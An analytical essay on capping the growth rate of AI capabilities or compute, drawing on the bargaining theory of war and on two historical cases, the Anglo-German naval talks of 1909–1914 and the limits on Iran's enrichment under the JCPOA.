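# Limiting how fast AI capabilities grow so that rivals can keep renegotiating

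## How the speed of a power shift affects bargaining

In AI governance, a rate cap limits how much AI capability, or the computing power used to build it, may grow in a given period. A level cap instead sets a ceiling that stays fixed for as long as the agreement lasts. Under a rate cap of 58 percent a year, the figure in a 2023 proposal, the largest permitted training run would become about ten times larger every five years.

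The argument for limiting the pace comes from the bargaining theory of war, a branch of international relations that treats war as a failed negotiation. On this theory, rivals can adjust a deal peacefully if the balance of power between them moves only a little from one round of talks to the next. If it moves a lot, the side about to weaken may do better by fighting, or by breaking the deal, while it still can. Power here means how well each side would do if talks failed and the two settled the matter by force or by racing. A power shift is a change in that expected result.

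Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, date the theory's beginnings to the mid-1990s. Until then, scholars mostly worked with an intuitive model in which states go to war to win. In the newer model, war leaves every side worse off than agreements they might have reached without fighting. Widely used textbooks now teach the newer model instead.

### Why a weakening state may fight now

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, one of them has a 40 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a tenth of the territory's value. Fighting is then worth 36 to that state and 54 to its opponent. Any peaceful split that gives the first state between 36 and 46 leaves both better off than a war would. The 10 they save by not fighting is the bargaining surplus. Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war*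 that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, which raises the question of why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one.

Fearon found essentially two reasons why states fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war. One is private information. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, and the case for rate caps rests on it. The side growing stronger cannot bind itself to keep the terms later, because no court or police force stands above states to enforce them. The Political Violence at a Glance blog post *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes a rising state that would like to guarantee it will not exploit its future position, and a declining state that would like to accept the guarantee. Both know the guarantee will be worthless once the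 rising state is dominant, so the declining state may attack first, even if neither side is malicious or misinformed.

*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) explains why a rising state often cannot buy off a declining one in advance. A state can hand over at most one year's benefits in a year. If the declining state requires more than that, the transfers have to run over several years, during which the rising state grows strong enough to stop making them. The declining state can foresee this. A slower shift reduces the problem because there is less to compensate each year and the rising state gains less by defaulting soon.

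Even when a prize cannot be split, as people might say of control over the most advanced AI, the obstacle to a peaceful settlement is still a problem of commitment. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that two states could draw lots for such a prize, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser of the draw might refuse to honour it.

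The same mechanism operates outside war. In a 2004 article, Powell finds it in coups by a rich elite that expects a poor majority to raise taxes once a crisis has passed, in rebellions against temporarily weak governments, and in parties that protect their policies with rigid procedures before losing office. In each case, someone takes an inefficient step to lock in a payoff before power shifts away from them. A state that sabotaged a rival's data centres, or left an AI agreement to race ahead, would be doing something similar. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that commitment problems increase the risk of a pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superhuman AI.

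### Powell's condition

Powell's 2006 article turns this reasoning into an inequality, which can be derived from a simple model. A rising state and a declining state divide a benefit worth 1 every year. Both value each year's benefit at δ times the previous year's, here 0.95, so the whole stream of benefits, including this year's, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 20. If the states fight, the war destroys a share d of the stream, here 0.1, and the winner takes the rest. The rising state would win a war this year with probability p(now), here 0.4, and a war next year with probability p(next).

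Fighting this year is worth p(now)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to the rising state, or 0.4 × 0.9 × 20 = 7.2. It is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 20 = 10.8 to the declining state. These values add up to 18 out of a total of 20, and the remaining 2 is the bargaining surplus.

To keep the peace, the rising state must offer the declining state at least 10.8. It can give up the whole of this year's benefit, which is worth 1. From next year on, it can credibly promise only what is left after it has taken for itself as much as it could win by fighting next year, since nobody would believe a promise to accept less. The most it can offer is therefore

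1 + δ × [1/(1 − δ) − p(next)(1 − d)/(1 − δ)].

If the declining state's payoff from fighting now, (1 − p(now))(1 − d)/(1 − δ), is larger than this, no offer can keep it from fighting. Cancelling terms on both sides leaves the condition under which peace cannot hold:

δp(next) − p(now) > d/(1 − d).

In Powell's general version of the model, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount a war would waste.

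Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.4 to 0.7, either in one year or in three yearly steps of 0.1.

| Change in the chance of winning | δp(next) − p(now) | Bar, d/(1 − d) | Can peace hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.7 in one year | 0.265 | 0.111 | No |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.111 | Possibly |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.070 | 0.111 | Possibly |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.065 | 0.111 | Possibly |

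The total shift in power is the same in both cases. If it happens suddenly, the rising state can promise at most 8.03, well below the 10.8 that the declining state expects from fighting. If it happens gradually, the rising state can promise up to 11.45 in the first year, which is enough.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to d, the share of the stream that a war would destroy. If d were only 2 percent, the threshold would fall to about 0.020, and each of the three gradual steps would exceed it. This matters for AI because it is hard to estimate how much a race would destroy. A government that thinks a race would destroy little will tolerate only a very slow shift.

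Staying below the bar does not guarantee peace either. The derivation used the most generous case, in which the declining state keeps everything in later years that the rising state could not win by force. Suppose that the rising state makes every offer instead, and that the declining state can only accept or fight. The rising state will then offer just enough to prevent a war each year and pocket the whole surplus. Looking ahead, the declining state can count on no more than next year's war payoff, and peace this year requires

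p(next) ≤ [p(now) + (1 − δ)d/(1 − d)]/δ.

From a starting point of 0.4, this gives 0.427. The largest tolerable step in the first year is about 0.027, compared with 0.138 in the generous case, and the three-year path in the table now ends in war at its first step. At the fastest pace that keeps the peace, the climb from 0.4 to 0.7 takes about nine years, and the rising state gives away the entire yearly benefit each year. The appendix to Powell's 2006 article has a related result for bargaining over territory that is itself a source of strength. It finds that a state with more bargaining power gets more of the surplus, and so can tolerate a larger shift against it.

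More frequent talks can have the same effect as a rate cap in the generous case, but not when the rising state makes every offer. A period in the model is the time between one chance to renegotiate and the next, so monthly talks would split the jump from 0.4 to 0.7 into twelve steps of 0.025. In the generous case, each step is far below the bar of 0.111. When the rising state makes every offer, the tolerable step shrinks with the period, to about 0.002 a month, or less than 0.03 a year. In that case only a slower shift helps, which a rate cap can provide.

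It is unclear how often real power shifts are fast enough to matter. Powell's 2004 article repeats his earlier suggestion that shifts caused by differences in economic growth are too small to explain wars in this way, and adds that plausible values for such simple models are very hard to determine. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* summarises his work with Alexandre Debs, which argues that most large and rapid shifts come from a state's decision to invest in arms. In their model, peace always prevails if rivals can see that decision perfectly, because a state does not start a build-up that it expects to provoke an attack. Starting a very large training run is also a decision to invest. If the result carries over, seeing what a rival is building may matter more than how fast it builds, though that peace would depend on the threat of an attack.

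In the theory, war can also start without a fast shift in power. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that chooses to talk gives that advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden power shift even if neither side's arsenal is growing. With d at 0.1 and very patient states, bargaining fails once attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a side's chance of winning by more than about 0.11. Bargaining can also fail when the balance of power is steady, because if deterring an attack year after year costs the two sides more than a war would destroy, at least one of them prefers the war. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might push the United States into starting a war. Limiting how fast AI capabilities grow would solve neither problem.

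### Bargaining over power itself

If a coming shift in power would prevent a deal, the two sides could bargain over the shift itself. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) models this. Two states divide a territory over two periods, as in the standard account, but each offer proposes a split of both the territory and the military resources that will determine the odds of winning in the next period. Every equilibrium of this model is peaceful, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. By giving up capabilities today, the rising state limits what it can demand tomorrow, and its promise to keep the deal becomes believable because it will lack the means to break it profitably.

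A rate cap on AI is a bargain of this kind because it limits how fast each side's strength grows. States have made many such bargains. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul limited France's rebuilt navy to two-thirds the size of the British fleet to avoid provoking a preventive attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and meant destroying 15 existing warships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put the coal and steel industries of France, Germany and other members under a common authority. Chadefaux interprets it as a way to let Germany's economy grow without suddenly changing its power relative to France.

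The result assumes that the parties can readily trade capabilities, an assumption Chadefaux then relaxes. A state may refuse to give up a capability that is useful as well as threatening. He doubts, for instance, that China would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. War then becomes possible again, especially when the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one, because the rising state values the large concessions it would have to make now more than the peace they would bring. AI is a difficult case because the same chips and models serve hospitals, businesses and armies.

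A state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against all the others, and if it would lose enough to them, fighting the first rival can be the better choice. A cap between two AI powers would face this problem if a third were catching up. Domestic politics can also block concessions. In 1930 a gunman shot the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi, who had accepted a naval agreement that many on the right regarded as a betrayal. A new leader may also abandon a schedule that a predecessor agreed to. Some capabilities, such as a first nuclear weapon, can't be divided into smaller steps, so no concession of the right size exists.

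Chadefaux's model also assumes that the agreed split of resources holds until the next round. A promise not to train a larger model is easier to break than an agreement to scrap battleships, which take years to replace. Unless each side can detect the other's violations in time to respond, rivals under a rate cap still face a commitment problem, now over the cap itself.

Even a rate cap that works perfectly does not determine how much the weaker side will keep. In the model above, once the balance has settled, the declining state's yearly share is between 0.54 and 0.64 if the rising state's chance of winning is 0.4, and between 0.27 and 0.37 if it is 0.7, depending on who makes the offers. The loss is 0.27 whoever makes the offers, and whether the chance of winning rose in one year or in nine. The two sides can keep agreeing on terms that both prefer to war while those terms get worse for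 the weaker one. To do better, the weaker side would have to use the talks to stop the shift partway, or to win something early that the stronger side cannot take back.

### Caps on compute and caps on capability

Proposals differ in what they cap. A cap on inputs limits what goes into an AI system, most often training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A cap on results limits what the finished system can do, as measured by tests or in some other way. The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, and the largest training runs use so many that writers count them in powers of ten. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a tenfold increase, so growth of 0.2 OOM a year is about 58 percent a year, slower than the largest training runs have grown in recent years.

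Compute is easier to count than capability, but it is an imperfect guide to capability because of algorithmic progress: researchers keep finding methods that reach the same result with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Suppose that two developers increase their training compute by 0.2 OOM a year, the most a cap allows, and that better methods halve the compute needed for the same result each year. Their effective compute then grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year, twice the factor the cap appears to allow. A cap on capability would catch this growth if tests could measure it and neither side could make its systems look weaker than they are.

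Power in the bargaining model is relative, which complicates both kinds of cap. If one country's largest training run uses 10²⁷ FLOP, another's uses 10²⁶, and both grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude in a year, the leader is still ten times ahead, but the gap has grown from 9 × 10²⁶ to about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Whether power has shifted depends on whether the ratio or the absolute gap decides who would prevail. If the ratio decides, the country behind can never catch up under a common rate cap, so it has little reason to sign. A level cap set above both runs would let it catch up once both reached the cap. After that, any shift would have to come from other sources, such as better methods or a larger number of chips running finished models.

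Powell's inequality uses a state's chance of winning, p, while the proposed caps limit FLOP or test scores. The theory gives no way to convert growth of 0.2 OOM (58 percent) a year into a yearly change in p. In the worked example, a change of 0.03 is too large if the rising state makes every offer, but a change of 0.1 can be small enough if it does not. A cap of 58 percent a year could therefore be either too high or low enough.

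## Slower battleship building: Britain and Germany, 1909–1914

Between 1909 and 1914, Britain and Germany made each other several offers to build battleships more slowly. Germany offered to delay part of its programme in return for a British promise of neutrality, and Britain proposed that both sides pause for a year. None of the offers led to an agreement, so the case cannot show whether a rate cap keeps the peace once it is in force. It does provide evidence about how much rivals will concede to get a slower pace.

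### The German Navy Laws and the British response

Germany fixed its building rate years ahead in public laws. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the Imperial Naval Office, steered them through the Reichstag, the German parliament. According to Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015), the first two laws aimed at a fleet with two capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers, the largest warships of the period) for every three British ones. Tirpitz expected a fleet of that size to have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and so to push Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power.

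In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. A German law of the same year provided for three large ships a year. A 1908 amendment raised the rate to four until 1911, after which it was to fall to two.

Germany's 1908 amendment sped up battleship building without increasing the planned size of the fleet. Its three sentences required ships to be replaced after 20 years, when battleships had previously served for 25, and set a building plan up to 1917 (Steinberg, 2009, *The Novelle of 1908*). An Admiralty spokesman told the House of Commons that the change left the fleet's nominal size the same and let Germany replace four battleships of 4,034 tons four years early (Hansard, 1911). The new ships were more than four times as large.

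In the 1908–09 programme Germany ordered four capital ships and Britain only two. Many in Britain also suspected that Germany was secretly building ahead of its timetable. After the "navy scare" of 1909 the British government ordered eight.

| Programme year | British capital ships | German capital ships | German share of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1907–08 | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 | 43% |
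| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 | 39% |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 | 40% |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 | 41% |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 | 40% |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 | 40% |

The table covers dreadnought-type ships that each government ordered for its own navy. It leaves out those that British dominions and colonies paid for.

The jump in the German share from 33 to 43 percent in a single year was a sudden power shift, but Britain could respond by building more ships, an option the simple bargaining model leaves out. It raised taxes to pay for them and reversed part of the German gain within a year. After that, the German share hardly moved. The shipbuilding was expensive for both countries. Maurer (2014), a historian at the US Naval War College, reports that between 1908 and 1912 Germany's naval budget almost doubled and Britain's grew by more than 40 percent.

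### Slower building in exchange for neutrality

Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg became German chancellor in July 1909 and soon told the British ambassador that he was ready to discuss the navy as part of a wider political understanding. *How Britain Strove for Peace*, a wartime pamphlet defending British policy, gives a detailed but partisan account of the talks. Bethmann said that the Reichstag would not accept a departure from the Navy Law as a whole, but that Germany could discuss "retarding the rate" of new building. He never defined the phrase. The British understood it to mean fewer ships in the early years and more in the later ones, with the same number complete by 1918.

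If Germany had put off one ship in 1910 and another in 1911, and ordered them in 1916 and 1917 instead, it would still have ordered the 20 capital ships that the law provided for between 1910 and 1917. If Britain had changed nothing, Germany's share of the running total in 1911–12 would have been 39 percent instead of 41, and the difference would have disappeared by the end of 1917.

In return, Bethmann wanted each country to promise not to attack the other, and to stand aside if a third power attacked the other. Britain had no objection to the first promise, but the second would have kept it out of almost any continental war. If Austria-Hungary began a war with Russia, Germany would join its ally, and France would have to help Russia, its own ally. Britain would then have had to stay out, even if Germany invaded Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had promised to defend.

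British neutrality would itself have been a large shift in power. If Germany had defeated France while Britain stood aside, it could then have turned its whole strength against Britain, and no promise made in 1909 would have held it back. This commitment problem was worse than the one the naval offer addressed. By agreeing, Britain would have accepted a large and possibly permanent loss of power to delay a small one, and it declined in the autumn of 1909.

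Britain also objected to the naval offer itself, because Germany would still build the same fleet, only later. Any saving would be temporary, since later British programmes would have to grow to match the delayed ships. The extra time for bargaining would have been worth little, because Britain was already matching the German programme and German naval law provided for a slower building rate from 1912 anyway.

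Even so, in August 1910 Britain stopped insisting on a reduction and offered to discuss "temporary retardation", together with a German promise not to enlarge the existing programme and an exchange of information about progress in the shipyards. Germany asked what Britain would promise in return. While the British were considering their answer, Emperor Wilhelm II told their ambassador that he would never agree to a limit on enlarging the programme. In May 1911 Germany withdrew the offer of retardation, saying that its shipyards needed steady orders. The pamphlet's objection to this explanation is fair, since the shipyards had needed those orders just as much when Bethmann made the offer.

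### The Haldane mission of February 1912

In July 1911 Germany sent a warship to Agadir in Morocco to put pressure on France, and the crisis that followed interrupted the talks. Early in 1912 the Emperor let London know that he would welcome a visit from a British minister. The cabinet sent Lord Haldane, the war minister, for exploratory talks that would not commit either government.

Haldane reached Berlin just after the Emperor had announced a new Navy Law. It added three capital ships, 15,000 men and many submarines, at a cost of about £13 million. Haldane told the Emperor and Tirpitz that Britain would probably lay down two ships for every one that Germany added. They could not agree on a ratio between the fleets, so they looked for a plan that did not state one. The two governments would sign a political agreement that did not mention ships, and the Emperor would then announce that it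 had changed his mind about the new law. Germany would delay the programme and spread the building over more years.

This was the old offer to build more slowly. But as *How Britain Strove for Peace* points out, Germany had enlarged the programme it was offering to slow down, and it proposed to make the promise only as an unwritten understanding. A country that sets its own baseline can raise it and then offer to build the increase slowly. A limit on the rate has little value unless the parties first agree on what they are slowing down from.

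The political terms were again the larger obstacle. Bethmann's draft bound each country to at least "benevolent neutrality" if the other became entangled in a war, with an exception for existing agreements. Haldane would promise only that Britain would make no unprovoked attack and join no aggressive combination. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, later told the German ambassador that Britain might have to fight alone afterwards if it stood aside while Germany crushed France. The Admiralty studied the draft law that Haldane had brought home and found far larger increases in small craft, submarines and crews than it had expected.

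*Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War*, a university thesis, rejects the common view that Bethmann never retreated from his demand for absolute neutrality. The exception in his draft partly supports this. But on 18 March 1912 he dismissed the British cabinet's final formula as worthless for his purpose, so any retreat he was ready to make fell short of what Britain would sign.

### Churchill's naval holiday

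On the same day Winston Churchill, by then First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister responsible for the navy), offered Germany a different kind of slowdown. He told the House of Commons that Britain would build two capital ships for every one that Germany added to its programme, but if Germany built fewer, Britain would cut its own programme by more. In 1913, for example, Germany could drop its three planned ships and Britain would drop five. He repeated the offer in March 1913 for the four British and two German ships due in 1914. He explained it most fully that October in a speech in Manchester, estimating that a pause would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

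The proposal avoided several of the problems that had caused the earlier talks to fail. It required no treaty or promise about neutrality, and it committed neither side for more than a year. Each side could see whether the other had started a ship and could resume building if it had. The proposal would also have left the balance almost unchanged. By the table's count, Germany's share would have been 40 percent at the end of 1913–14 whether or not the two sides had skipped that year's ships.

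Germany refused because its leaders were not satisfied with the naval balance that a pause would have preserved. Maurer writes that Tirpitz saw the offer as an attempt to stop the fleet's growth and keep Germany from becoming a world power. The Emperor sent word that a holiday "would only be possible between allies", and he treated any limit as an attack on his right to decide how much sea power Germany needed. The government wanted a political understanding with Britain first. A pause would also have left shipyard workers without jobs, and Tirpitz feared that it would strengthen his opponents in the Reichstag, where the Social Democrats had been the largest party since January 1912. In February 1914 he told the Reichstag's budget committee that Berlin would reject even a formal British proposal.

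Churchill had little support at home either. Senior Foreign Office officials thought negotiating with Germany was dangerous, and the British ambassador in Berlin believed that steady British building would do more to discourage the Germans. Bönker concludes that the talk of a naval holiday was purely propaganda. Maurer treats it as a serious attempt to end the race, and cites the German ambassador's report that Churchill meant it. Churchill's letters are consistent with both views. In May 1914 he wrote that he did not expect an agreement, and that he hoped to use the attempt against opponents of naval spending in his own party.

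That month he wanted to raise the matter with Tirpitz at the Kiel regatta. His list for the talks included limits on the size of capital ships and mutual inspections, which he thought would reduce spying and suspicion. Grey and the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, stopped the visit.

### What each side could see, and what they never settled

Battleships were easy to count because they took years to build on open slipways and German law specified how many to expect. It was harder to tell how quickly each ship was progressing, which Britain and Germany would have needed to know to limit the tempo of building. In the scare of 1909, British ministers feared that German yards were starting work before the official date. Early that year Germany refused a British proposal to let naval attachés see how far construction had advanced. In November 1910 Bethmann supplied official completion dates, but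 the talks on a regular exchange failed. Britain accepted the German conditions on all essential points in January 1912, but Berlin never replied. In March 1911 Bethmann had told the Reichstag that control was impracticable, since no country would weaken its defences without being certain that its neighbour was not secretly exceeding its share.

Britain and Germany never agreed on a final ratio between their fleets. Tirpitz wanted two German ships for every three British ones. After the war he claimed that in 1913 he had accepted Churchill's ratio of six to ten. Weapons and Warfare's *Pre WWI Imperial German Navy Strategy* (2016), a post on a military history site, reports the claim along with the historian Robert Massie's doubts about it. Massie argues that each country had simply built the capital ships it could afford.

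For 26 German capital ships, the two ratios would allow Britain 39 and about 43. Disagreement over which ships to count could make a bigger difference than the roughly four ships between them. On the table's figures Britain had ordered exactly 39, so Germany had reached the ratio Tirpitz wanted. Bönker counts 45 British ships in service or under construction when the war began, partly because he includes ships that the British government had not ordered for itself. On that count Germany was short of even the lower ratio.

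### How far the pace mattered

Most of the evidence suggests that the talks failed for reasons other than the speed of building. Bönker judges that they "never stood a chance", because neither government would sign anything that left it worse off and Tirpitz could block any compromise the chancellor reached. Slower building was not enough for either government, because Britain wanted to keep a clear superiority at a lower cost, while Germany wanted either a stronger fleet or a political gain that would make up for a weaker one.

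The race also played a smaller part in the outbreak of war than is often assumed. In Bönker's account, Britain had won it almost as soon as it began, and it did not cause the decision to go to war in 1914. In *Détente 1914*, Otte (2013) describes relations between the great powers as improving on the eve of the war and argues that the rivalry with Germany was not the central concern of British policy. Historians of the Royal Navy have also played down the German naval challenge, although scholars of German naval policy still regard it as serious.

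Bönker does find an indirect link between the naval race and the war. Losing the race deepened German leaders' fear that Germany was losing its place as a world power, and he considers that fear a necessary condition for the risks they took in July 1914. In bargaining terms, they saw Germany as the declining state. Slower building would have eased the fear only if it had also given Germany a better final ratio or some other lasting gain, and Britain would not offer either on terms that Germany would accept.

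## Limits on the growth of Iran's uranium enrichment, 2015–2025

In July 2015, Iran agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. Iran kept within the limits of this agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), until 2019. Churchill's naval holiday, by contrast, would have limited both sides, and Britain and Germany never agreed to slow their naval building.

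Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* explains that most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent.

### Breakout time as a design target

Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned all restrictions. Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* puts that amount at 25 kilograms enriched to 90 percent. Breakout time doesn't include the work of building the weapon. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American estimates put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. KPBS (2015) reported that the negotiators wanted at least a year, so that other countries would have time to respond if Iran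 tried to build a bomb. Some proposals for limiting AI use the same measure.

Breakout time depends on how fast a country's centrifuges enrich uranium, how much enriched uranium it already holds, and how enriched that stock is, because the later stages of enrichment take much less work than the early ones. The 2015 nuclear deal limited all three. Iran cut its installed centrifuges by about two thirds, to 6,104, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015), and only 5,060 of them were allowed to enrich uranium. Its stockpile of enriched uranium fell from 10,000 to 300 kilograms.

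The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) sets out the assumptions behind the 12-month breakout estimate. Iran would start with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model, and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas, and would not reinstall the better IR-2m machines it had put into storage. The Institute, a Washington research group critical of the deal, thought Iran probably would reinstall them, which it estimated would cut breakout time to seven months.

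### The limits and their expiry dates

The limits took effect on 16 January 2016, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, verified that Iran had taken its first steps under the deal. *Annex I* (published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS) is the technical part of the deal and gives the length of the limits in years. The table converts these lengths into dates.

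| Subject | Limit | Scheduled end |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 IR-1 machines, all at Natanz | January 2026 |
| Testing newer centrifuges with uranium | Four models, in small numbers | January 2026 |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | January 2031 |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent | January 2031 |
| Enrichment sites | Natanz only, and none at the Fordow plant | January 2031 |
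| Monitoring of centrifuge rotor tubes | Inventory and surveillance | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | All production and imports | January 2041 |

The research schedule slowed the arrival of better centrifuges but did not stop it. An IR-1 produces about 1 separative work unit (SWU) a year, an IR-2m or IR-4 about 3.7, and an IR-6 about 6.5. The Institute projected about 13 for the IR-8, which had not yet enriched any uranium. Iran could test the newer models with uranium only if it did not accumulate the enriched product. From mid-2024 it could test up to 30 IR-6 and 30 IR-8 machines. From January 2024 it could also build up to 200 of each a year, but without their spinning rotors until January 2026.

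The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, warned that that last provision would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the first limits ended. By January 2026 Iran could have held 400 unfinished machines of each type. By the Institute's estimates, these could have done about 7,800 SWU a year once they had rotors, more than the 5,060 IR-1s then enriching uranium. Inspectors were to watch the stored machines continuously, so they would probably have seen a surge, but it could still have been fast.

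### The growth schedule for years 11 to 13

The JCPOA set a fixed cap on Iran's enrichment capacity for its first ten years. Under the main text, reproduced in USIP's *2015 Final Nuclear Deal* (2015), a "gradual evolution, at a reasonable pace" would follow. Iran's long-term enrichment plan quantified that pace, but the parties kept the plan confidential. The Associated Press obtained it in July 2016, and the Institute published its contents the next month.

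The plan capped the growth rate of Iran's enrichment capacity for three years. Starting in January 2026, Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges. Capacity would rise at a roughly constant rate from about 5,060 to 12,500 SWU a year by January 2029, an average increase of about 35 percent a year. After that, the plan set no limit on those two models, and Iran intended to expand quickly to 100,000 SWU a year.

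The Institute estimated future breakout times by assuming that they were inversely proportional to capacity, so doubling capacity would halve the time. The following figures apply its method to each year of the schedule.

| Date | Capacity (SWU a year) | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5,060 | 12 months |
| January 2027 | 7,540 | 8 months |
| January 2028 | 10,020 | 6 months |
| January 2029 | 12,500 | 5 months |
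| After the schedule, at Iran's intended capacity | 100,000 | about 18 days |

The Institute's own estimate of the breakout time in January 2029 was four months, because it included two test groups of IR-6 and IR-8 machines. The Institute noted that simple scaling may underestimate breakout times.

With steady growth in capacity, breakout time would have fallen by four months in the first year of the schedule and by only about one month in the third. For it to fall by the same amount each year, Iran would have had to add about 1,250 SWU in the first year and 4,100 in the third. If a weakening rival reacts to the size of each fall in breakout time, as in bargaining theory, the limit should have applied to breakout time rather than to capacity.

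The plan also had to account for improvements in centrifuges. Iran could install 3,500 IR-4s if each produced 3.6 SWU or less, but only 2,500 if each produced 5 or more. At 3.6 and at 5 SWU, the total came to about 12,500. Because the limit fell no further above 5 SWU, 2,500 machines producing 6 each would have given Iran 15,000 SWU, so the Institute thought that Iran had a reason to raise rotor speeds. Algorithmic progress can get around a cap on training compute in much the same way.

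### The dispute over the expiry dates

Critics argued that limits with end dates only postponed the capability. In an interview with National Public Radio in April 2015, three months before the final deal, President Obama described a "more relevant fear" that in years 13 to 15 of the deal Iran would have advanced centrifuges and "the breakout times would have shrunk almost down to zero" (Iran Watch, *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*, 2015). Republicans, including House Speaker John Boehner, used the remark to argue that the plan was weak, Texas Public Radio (2015) reported.

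The State Department soon walked the remark back, according to The Times of Israel's *Washington walks back ‘near-zero’ Iran breakout time comment*. But in the same interview Obama also said that breakout times in years 13 and 14 might be "much shorter". That August he gave a milder answer, saying that after 15 years breakout would return to roughly its level at the time, "a matter of months" (TheBlaze, 2015). The table is consistent with either answer, depending on how quickly Iran expanded enrichment after 2029.

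Obama argued that the deal would be worth having even if Iran never changed. It would keep breakout time at a year or more for over a decade, up from two to three months. By the end of that period, American officials would know far more about the programme, and a future president would have the same options Obama had.

The last claim is the weakest. One of a president's options is a military strike, which requires detecting a breakout and deciding to act before it succeeds. That is much easier with a year's warning than with 18 days. Better knowledge of the programme would have made up for some of the lost time, but only if inspections continued.

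Other officials answered that the limits would not all end at once. In an Associated Press report carried by CBS News, an unnamed US official said that breakout "does not go off a cliff" after year 10, largely because the stockpile limit lasted until year 15. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said the administration had always presented the one-year minimum breakout time as a ten-year target, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says*. Iran's promise not to build a nuclear weapon had no end date.

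The countries could also have used the years gained to reach another agreement. The deal provided for ministers to meet at least every two years to review progress and decide by consensus, so Iran could have blocked any extension. Because the limits would expire if the talks failed, Iran's bargaining position would have improved as the expiry dates approached. The other countries would probably have had to offer something new for each extra year of limits.

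The Institute expected the planned expansion to raise tensions dramatically and increase the chance of military conflict, possibly from year 9 and certainly by year 13. It wanted the other powers to persuade Iran to give up most of its enrichment programme. Obama doubted that more pressure would produce a better deal.

### The American withdrawal and Iran's response

In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the JCPOA. His objections included the deal's expiry dates and matters outside the deal, such as Iran's missiles. The United States then restored its sanctions. Iran had said in the text of the deal that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop keeping some or all of its commitments.

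Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then exceeded them step by step. The IAEA began verifying breaches in July 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). By February 2021 Iran had ended the additional monitoring the deal required. That April it began enriching uranium to 60 percent with a group of IR-6 centrifuges, a model the deal still restricted to small-scale tests.

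Breakout time was two or three months before the deal and a year under it. In March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated "probably less than one week". The latest estimate covers only the time needed to produce the material for a weapon. According to Legis1's summary of the congressional report, US intelligence had not established that Iran was building a weapon.

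Returning to the deal would not have restored the full one-year breakout time. Even if Iran had removed centrifuges and shipped uranium abroad, it would still have known how to run advanced centrifuges. *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies enrichment to 60 percent and the wider use of advanced centrifuges as the two steps that taught Iran most. The Congressional Research Service reports that State Department officials expected a breakout time of less than a year under a restored deal because of this knowledge.

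### Strikes, returning sanctions and the loss of inspection

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors were due there the next day, when a bombing campaign began. Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war. Before the strikes, US intelligence estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards it estimated about nine to twelve months, three sources told Reuters, as JNS reported. These estimates are for a finished weapon, so they are not comparable with breakout times.

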